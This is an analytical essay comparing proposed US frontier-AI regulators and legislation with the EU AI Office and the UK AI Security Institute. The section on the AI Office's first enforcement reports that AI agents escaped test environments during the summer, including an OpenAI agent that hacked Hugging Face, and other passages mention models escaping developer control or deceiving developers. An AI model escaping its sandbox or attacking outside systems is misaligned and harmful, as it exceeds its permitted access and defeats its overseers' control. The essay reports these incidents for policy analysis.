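Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. In June Google adopted the structure in a policy paper and called its version a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body of this kind and told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, in which the new body would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan.

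Under Hassabis's plan, the leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Its staff would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

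According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Established firms can gain from strict rules, so the companies' support does not show that the plan is weak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, objected to the voluntary first stage. He accepted the practical case for it but wanted a precise timetable for making the rules mandatory. Hassabis's condition for that change is that the tests have proved effective, and people could easily disagree about when they have.

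### A design with the details filled in

Thomas's version is mandatory from the start and much more specific. Any organisation with a model trained using 10²⁶ or more operations would have to belong. An H100, the chip many leading developers used in 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ such operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run at the threshold would therefore occupy about 32,000 of these chips for three months. Only a handful of models on the market had passed it when Thomas wrote. He admits that the threshold measures the scale of training instead of what a model can do, and he wants a capability test to replace it eventually. The supervising agency would make that change, because member companies would be tempted to set the membership criteria to suit themselves.

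Thomas rejects the SEC as the supervisor because, although it knows how to oversee self-regulators, it could not test a model for biological or hacking threats. He prefers an agency built from the parts of the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, that evaluate models and coordinate with other agencies. It would move out of the standards institute but stay in the department. Every rule would need the agency's approval. The agency could also ask the private body for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate.

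The private body's staff would audit developers on everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models, including those used only internally, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. A company that disputed a finding would first enter a settlement process. If that failed, it could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a similar dispute process available in June 2026.

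A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the regulator, within limits set by statute. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million on every $100 billion of sales. The sellers would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its contribution. This protects well against one form of regulatory capture, but start-ups that rent computing power would help to pay for the regulator without having a vote in it.

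Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model until the private body had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of publicly downloadable models that had passed tests, and businesses could not deploy a downloadable model unless it was registered. Thomas concedes that this would work better for businesses than for individuals, because no blocking technique will reliably stop individuals.

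### Five members instead of three thousand

FINRA's elected seats would be hard to copy for an AI regulator. FINRA has thousands of member brokerages, so no single firm controls many votes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, so each could control a large share of the vote.

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. If each of five companies had a seat at first, which he says may be politically necessary, there would be seven or eight independents. He also wants every new independent governor to win a majority in each group. The sitting independents could reject a candidate who seemed too friendly to industry, and the supervisor could veto one, but three companies could reject any candidate they thought would regulate them too strictly.

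Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, raise a related worry about FINRA, which they call "composition drift". The public governors keep their formal majority, but their own interests change and the board pays less attention to the public.

Thomas counters that companies want their rivals inspected, because each rule burdens some of them more than others. That is plausible for a rule that mainly affects one company, but less so for one that would delay everyone's next model. Five companies that meet regularly might also learn not to push for inspections of one another.

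The private board's independence from the president has limits too. American courts do not let a private body make binding law unless a government agency keeps control of it. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse-racing regulator because the FTC could not change the regulator's rules on its own. Congress gave the FTC that power within six weeks. An AI board would need a supervising agency with similar power, and the president would control that agency. A president who wanted weak rules could have the agency reject strong ones, or could bypass the board and use the agency's own enforcement power to punish a company. Thomas would add public comment and judicial review to make misuse harder.

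Congress has also tried a design that gives the industry no votes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which it created in 2002 to inspect auditors, is a non-profit corporation that hires outside the civil service and is funded by levies. The SEC appoints all its members. Thomas says that Congress has never given a direct regulator these freedoms, but this board is close to a counterexample. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be free to dismiss the members, and in 2025 the SEC's new chairman asked the board's head to resign. So since *Trump v. Slaughter*, founders of a regulator who want to exclude companies from appointments will probably have to accept the president's influence over them.

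### Pay and secrets

The case for a private body is strongest on hiring. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000. In June 2026 a House draft called the Great American AI Act proposed $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, a research institute. At Thomas's rate, employing about 100 engineers would use the entire budget.

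Higher pay does not solve the whole problem, because most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them or hope to. Thomas would bring some of them in on temporary transfers to help draft rules. This keeps the expertise current but also brings in the companies' habits, much as DiMaggio and Powell would expect. Nguyen and colleagues would rather turn evaluation into a profession, with scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a route into the industry, though this would take years.

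FINRA has hardly had to deal with secrecy because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, nothing in a broker's books is itself a national security asset. An AI evaluator's findings might include a working method for attacking a power grid, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. The evaluator could in effect become part of the intelligence agencies if officials classify too much, but if its staff avoid classified subjects, the country might first learn of a dangerous ability from an enemy. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. They also want a small group of cleared intelligence staff to inform the tests without writing them.

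A private regulator could also be less open to the public, a problem the proposals mostly do not address. Because FINRA is a private body, it does not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Unless Congress wrote disclosure duties into the statute, outsiders could know even less about a private AI regulator than about the unpublished framework of August 2026.

### An agency that can refuse

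Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency with the power to block the release of an AI model, and he likens it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The maker of a new airliner agrees with the FAA on which safety standards apply, then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. Airlines cannot carry passengers in the plane until the FAA certifies it, and the FAA can still ground the fleet afterward.

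The important feature here is that the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in the autumn would put that burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

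Under this rule, the FAA would have to let a new airliner fly unless it could show that a crash was imminent. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft a set of sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. He has a point, because the Commerce Department did not have to find that a catastrophe was imminent before sending its letter to Anthropic in June. But the breadth of the department's authority also made that letter very hard to challenge.

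Aviation also shows the risks of delegation. The FAA has long authorised manufacturers' employees to check parts of their own company's work on its behalf. Boeing's staff did much of this checking for the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had full legal power to refuse to certify the plane, but it did not properly understand the software, partly because Boeing had not explained it fully, and it had left much of the assessment to the company.

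An AI agency would start with less knowledge than the FAA had. Aircraft standards draw on a century of accidents, whereas Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top, and testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results. A model may also change after the test. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and would acknowledge that early assessments deserve only provisional confidence. This is sensible, but it gives an agency weaker grounds for refusing a particular model, and the comparison with the FAA was meant to justify that power.

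### OpenAI's blueprint and the clock

OpenAI's policy paper of June 2026 proposes building on CAISI, which Thomas agrees has the core expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology annotates what appears to be this blueprint, whose central requirement is a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before a model's release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

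American drug law once set a similar deadline. Under the 1938 Act, a manufacturer could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 a medical officer there, Frances Kelsey, doubted the evidence for thalidomide. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until reports arrived from Europe that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. Kelsey could delay approval, and her agency could refuse it. According to the institute, CAISI could not refuse, and opponents of testing could weaken it by cutting its budget.

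Kahn reports that by July 2026 the administration had replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months. Excluding people who have worked at the leading developers limits an agency's conflicts of interest but leaves it with few qualified candidates.

As a backstop, the blueprint would give developers no blanket exemption from liability for severe harm. This could make them careful even where CAISI's opinion does not bind them. Liability works less well for the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

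### Who chooses the verifier?

The remaining design leaves most testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government authorises to check whether a developer meets safety standards. Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite a statute. The government would revoke the licence of a verifier whose work turned out badly.

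Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities paid agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The comparison fits private verifiers better than it fits FINRA. A broker pays FINRA but cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, whereas a bank could look for another rating agency. If developers choose their own verifiers, competition could have the same effect, because developers may prefer the most lenient method. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but the government would need evidence that a verifier's work was poor, and for rare catastrophes that evidence may come too late.

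An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of how much the arrangement matters. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The study changed several things at once, so it does not show that random assignment alone would be enough. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether a model could deceive its developer. Still, a legislature that wanted private verifiers could copy all three measures.

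The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI now rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing tools but not for defining "safe", and would have public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations.

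A simpler difficulty is that the verifiers barely exist. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the government must do the testing until a private market develops, and must keep the authority to act once one does. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five companies to assess, government testers could be both faster and more independent than a new private industry. Having so few developers also weakens the case for many competing verifiers.

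### FRONTIER, as introduced and as revised

Three bills contain versions of these ideas. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the shorter FRONTIER Act from the Great American AI Act, which the think tank FAI describes as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

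The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty in the July version, each including the ones before it:

- Every developer of a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a risk framework, follow it, and undergo a yearly audit.
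- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

The auditor at the middle level checks only whether the company follows its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether its precautions are adequate. This difference spares smaller companies the most expensive duty and largely answers the objection that regulation would shut them out. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales would stay at the lowest level however powerful its models became. The new under secretary of commerce in charge could raise the thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, although dangerous abilities may need less computing power as training methods improve.

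The verifier would apply a cost-benefit test, accepting precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a verifier expects $500 billion of benefits from a model and sees a 1 per cent chance that it will cause $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. At 6 per cent, the expected loss is $600 billion and it fails. Nobody has the data to tell 1 per cent from 6 per cent for an event that has never happened, so in practice the result would depend on the verifier's assumptions.

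A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and what the company must do to end it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

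These rules respond to what happened in June. The same secretary would hold the power, but he would have to explain his order, and it would expire. The July version also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still try an export order based on another national security threat, and a court would have to decide whether the order evaded the procedure.

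This version's power to stop a model is closer to the one in Anthropic's draft than Hashim's criticism suggests. Both require an imminent risk and use the same figures for deaths and damage. FRONTIER's licensed verifiers would add continuous supervision before a risk became imminent, but failing their assessment would not in itself stop a release.

In exchange for these duties, the July bill would have barred states from imposing their own on the same subjects, as California's safety reporting law does. Companies had long wanted one national rule. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and that version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte had not joined the revised version by early December.

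### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reports. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration has been doing. The burden of proof would fall on developers, as it falls on aircraft manufacturers under the FAA, although private verifiers would supply much of the evidence.

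The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions.

Its most unusual clause would let CAISI make companies state and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which, Hashim and colleagues note, could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The clause is more like the 14-day limit on embryo research than the approval of a drug or an aircraft, because it restricts what researchers may do before there is a product. It would be much harder to enforce, because people disagree about how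 to measure growth in abilities, and a company could choose the measure that makes its progress look slow.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Secretary of commerce |
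| What is binding | Transparency and verification, but no federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, liability and possible limits on growth |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised summary published | Introduced | Discussion draft |

All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. A similar conflict between regulating and promoting an industry helped to end the Atomic Energy Commission. Thomas accepts the department's pro-business leaning, arguing that it matters less now that presidents set every agency's direction. That seems too quick, because even if a president orders the department to be strict, its staff, contacts and routine work will still have developed around helping companies sell things.

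Set beside the other designs, the July version of FRONTIER, which has the fullest published detail, gives these answers to the five questions:

| | Self-regulatory body (Thomas) | CAISI review (OpenAI's blueprint) | Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER, July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A new statute, with compulsory membership | A new statute | A new statute |
| Staff | Highly paid engineers outside the civil service | CAISI's testers, with private assessors | Private verifiers, under Commerce officials |
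| Who pays | A levy on computing power | Congress for CAISI | Developers for the verifiers, Congress for the officials |
| Decision rule | Pass a set of safety tests | Evaluate, then leave the choice to the developer | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, and an imminent risk allows suspension |
| Who can overrule it | The supervising agency, then the courts | The developer can release anyway | The courts |
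| Form | Copied | Layered | Layered |

FRONTIER counts as layered because an existing department would hold the power to refuse, even though the verifiers would be new. SAFE AI and MONITOR would also add powers to that department. Only the FINRA-style plan would create a new organisation, and it copies an existing one more openly than the other proposals do.

### Prospects in Congress

Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Meanwhile, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state laws, according to Reuters reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

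Advocacy groups opposed that bargain. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the government to write binding standards and let states add to them. By December, all three main bills left stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs called SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

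None of the three is likely to pass soon. The SAFE AI sponsors released their draft text only on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and were still asking for comments. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when its unfinished bills will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, but any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In September, Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.

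Even if Congress passed one of these bills quickly, it would take effect slowly. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write its main rules. SAFE AI would give the secretary of commerce emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other provisions would start after 18 months. If Congress passed SAFE AI in March 2027, most of the Act would take effect in September 2028, more than two years after the letter to Anthropic.

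## The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

The bills in Congress would give American officials powers that European officials already have. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), has been able to demand documents from AI developers, test their models and tell them to take a model off the market. It exercises these powers through its AI Office. Britain's AI Security Institute has more people studying these models, but it has no legal power over developers.

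The two bodies do much of the same technical work. Both study whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could escape human control. Researchers have moved between them in both directions. But they belong to different civil services, so comparing them gives some idea of whether an institution's form depends on its work or on the government around it. The comparison is rough, because only the AI Office has a law to enforce.

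### A product-safety law with a chapter added

In the 1980s European governments adopted a method for regulating goods such as toys and lifts. Legislators set general safety requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks its own product against the standards, using an outside inspector for riskier goods, and attaches a "CE" mark. National authorities can pull unsafe products from sale, but in most cases no official approves a product before it is sold.

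The Commission followed this method when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few practices and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. This works if a system has an identifiable purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not have one, since the same model could screen applicants or write their cover letters.

Legislators therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

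National authorities enforce most European product law, but few of them could examine a frontier model, so legislators made the Commission alone responsible for enforcing this chapter. According to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Commission had already created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, about six months before the Act entered into force. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, and the Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission.

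The EU would have found it hard to give a separate agency the same powers. Since a 1958 judgment, European courts have limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to bodies that the treaties do not mention. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, evaluates new drugs, but the Commission formally authorises their sale.

### From a request to a recall

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out three powers, which the office can use in order of severity:

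1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information, such as technical descriptions and safety reports.
2. If these are insufficient, or if independent experts raise an alarm about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer has to give access, which can include the source code.
3. It can tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk and, in the worst case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

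Before the second and third steps, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Christoph notes that this closely resembles European competition law, under which companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He says the maximum is only 1 per cent for ignoring a request for information or refusing access, but Article 101 of the Act sets it at 3 per cent for those offences too.

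A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the systemic-risk threshold, but it does not need permission to release the model and can go ahead while officials look for problems. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, each developer writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk and explains them to the office. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta has not, and the Commission has warned in its guidelines that companies outside the code should expect more requests for information.

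The law firm WSGR says developers generally have extra time, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Who supervises which system

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before enforcement began. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) lists the office's new powers, which include inspecting premises and imposing repeated penalties until a company complies.

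The package also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the office now supervises both. A start-up that builds a tutoring service on OpenAI's model generally answers to a national authority. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It does not have exclusive control over police, border, court and some financial uses, and a separate data protection body supervises the EU's own institutions.

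A third change delayed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. These rules are the part of the Act most directly copied from product-safety law, and they will start after the chapter that legislators added for models, which began on time.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and the national authorities. It can send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. Officials can then evaluate a model without first finding a gap in the developer's documents, but the Act does not require the Commission to act on the alert. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began, and enforcement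 will depend on member states appointing their national authorities and giving them enough resources.

### The first questions

On 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision before then as very cooperative. Mätzler runs a firm that represents developers in Europe, so he saw this from their side. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the letters went to more than 30 companies. Some dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. Others dealt with copyright and training data, especially those sent to companies that had stayed away from earlier voluntary talks.

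The Commission's tone hardened in September. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should get their house in order and that officials could even recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by early December, no enforcement beyond asking questions had been reported.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies under scrutiny over the summer's escapes from test environments. In one escape, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient.

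*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. On one reading, a model that hacks a company from inside a laboratory is not yet a product, so product law does not apply. On the other, the Act covers the incidents because it requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks from "development" as well as from sale and use.

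The second reading fits the purpose of that chapter better, but the first follows naturally from the older method. Product-safety law assumes that a product becomes dangerous to the public when someone sells it. That is true of toys and lifts but was not true of the model that attacked Hugging Face, and recalling a model from customers would not have prevented the attack.

### Hiring under the Commission's rules

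The office had 145 staff in July 2026. The two teams that enforce the rules for models had 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives nearly the same figures and reports that the Commission has begun advertising contract posts. The 38 extra posts would bring the two teams to about 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that they needed at least 200.

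Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the obstacles to recruitment in autumn 2025. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, and though lightly taxed, they were far below what leading AI companies pay. Recruits had to be EU citizens. Managers also felt pressure to balance nationalities, although apparently no written rule required it. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

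The office said at the time that it had more than 125 staff and would recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have given it about 160 staff by January 2026 if nobody had left, but it was still 15 short of that in July. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about nineteen months later.

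### A start-up inside a British ministry

The British institute was set up much faster. In the spring of 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the newest AI models. He also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and later recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November 2023 he announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

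Ministers openly modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines in 2020. Each was a small team of specialists inside a ministry, with a chair from the investment world and direct access to the prime minister. Neither needed an Act of Parliament. This structure had worked well for buying vaccines quickly from companies that wanted to sell them, but testing AI models requires access that companies may prefer not to give.

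The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was only a few months old, but it departed from several usual civil service practices. It could pay above the usual scales through an allowance, which made up about half of a £145,000 salary in some 2025 job advertisements. It could also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that it was meant to work like "great startups within government".

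By August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. That was more than twice the size of the EU's AI safety team a year later. The institute's starting budget was also about double the €46.5 million that the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, estimated for the AI Office. Geoffrey Irving had joined the institute from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two members of the AI Office had moved to the institute that year, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from the institute to the AI Office.

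### From safety to security

In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications. His *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. The institute would work more closely with the security agencies. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, Kyle also presented the change as part of a plan for growth, reasoning that people adopt technology they trust.

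AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the change as a turn towards using frontier models in defence, where the models' weaknesses could endanger national security. The UK institute had been testing models for weapons and hacking risks before 2025, so its technical work probably changed less than the new name suggests. But the new mandate affected which harms it was likely to look for. For example, a security body has a less obvious reason than a safety body to study a model that treats job applicants unfairly.

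The government did not legislate when it renamed the institute. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants the government to keep that promise. In March 2025 ministers still told Parliament of their ambition to legislate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use", as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. Under that approach, a health regulator would oversee a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator would oversee a lending system, but nobody would regulate the model behind both. Ministers gave similar answers in October 2025 and May 2026.

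The summer's incidents led the government to change its wording on legislation. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The measures under study included reporting serious incidents and near misses through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, but did not include a power for the institute to demand a model or stop a release.

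### Testing by invitation

The institute depends on developers to give it access to their models. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some had refused it access before release, despite agreeing to pre-release testing at the 2023 summit, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. Access later improved. In April 2026 the institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos, which led other countries to ask for advice, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

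By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In October the government announced that the institute was evaluating the newest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This wording suggests that the US government had some say in what British testers could see. The June letter from the American commerce secretary had shown that the US government could stop foreigners from using a model at all.

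In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the break-up is a mistake, because such moves take time and money and the AI minister now works across two departments instead of one. On the other hand, the move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, the only person with authority over every department.

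Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget includes an additional £120 million for the UK institute, more than the taskforce started with.

One drawback of the institute's informality is that, without a statute, it has no statutory duty to report to Parliament, although its ministers still have to answer questions. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs were away. He told its director that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

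On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Burnham a letter about the growing risks of AI, which his office published the next day. The letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In response, Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI and asked developers to be transparent, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes. Under existing law, he could do little more than make requests of the companies.

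### The five answers

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A Commission decision, then the AI Act | A decision by ministers, and developers' consent |
| Staff | Commission officials and contract staff, normally EU citizens | Civil servants, some on special pay, of many nationalities |
| Who pays | The EU budget | The British Treasury |
| Decision rule | Developers must keep systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they first write themselves | Measure serious risks and report them |
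| Who can overrule it | The commissioners and the EU courts | Ministers; developers can ignore its findings |
| Form | Layered | Copied |

The AI Office counts as layered because legislators gave the power to withdraw a model to the European Commission, which already policed cartels and online platforms. The British institute cannot refuse anything, so its form has to be judged as a whole, and most of that form came from the Vaccine Taskforce.

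### What legal powers would cost the institute

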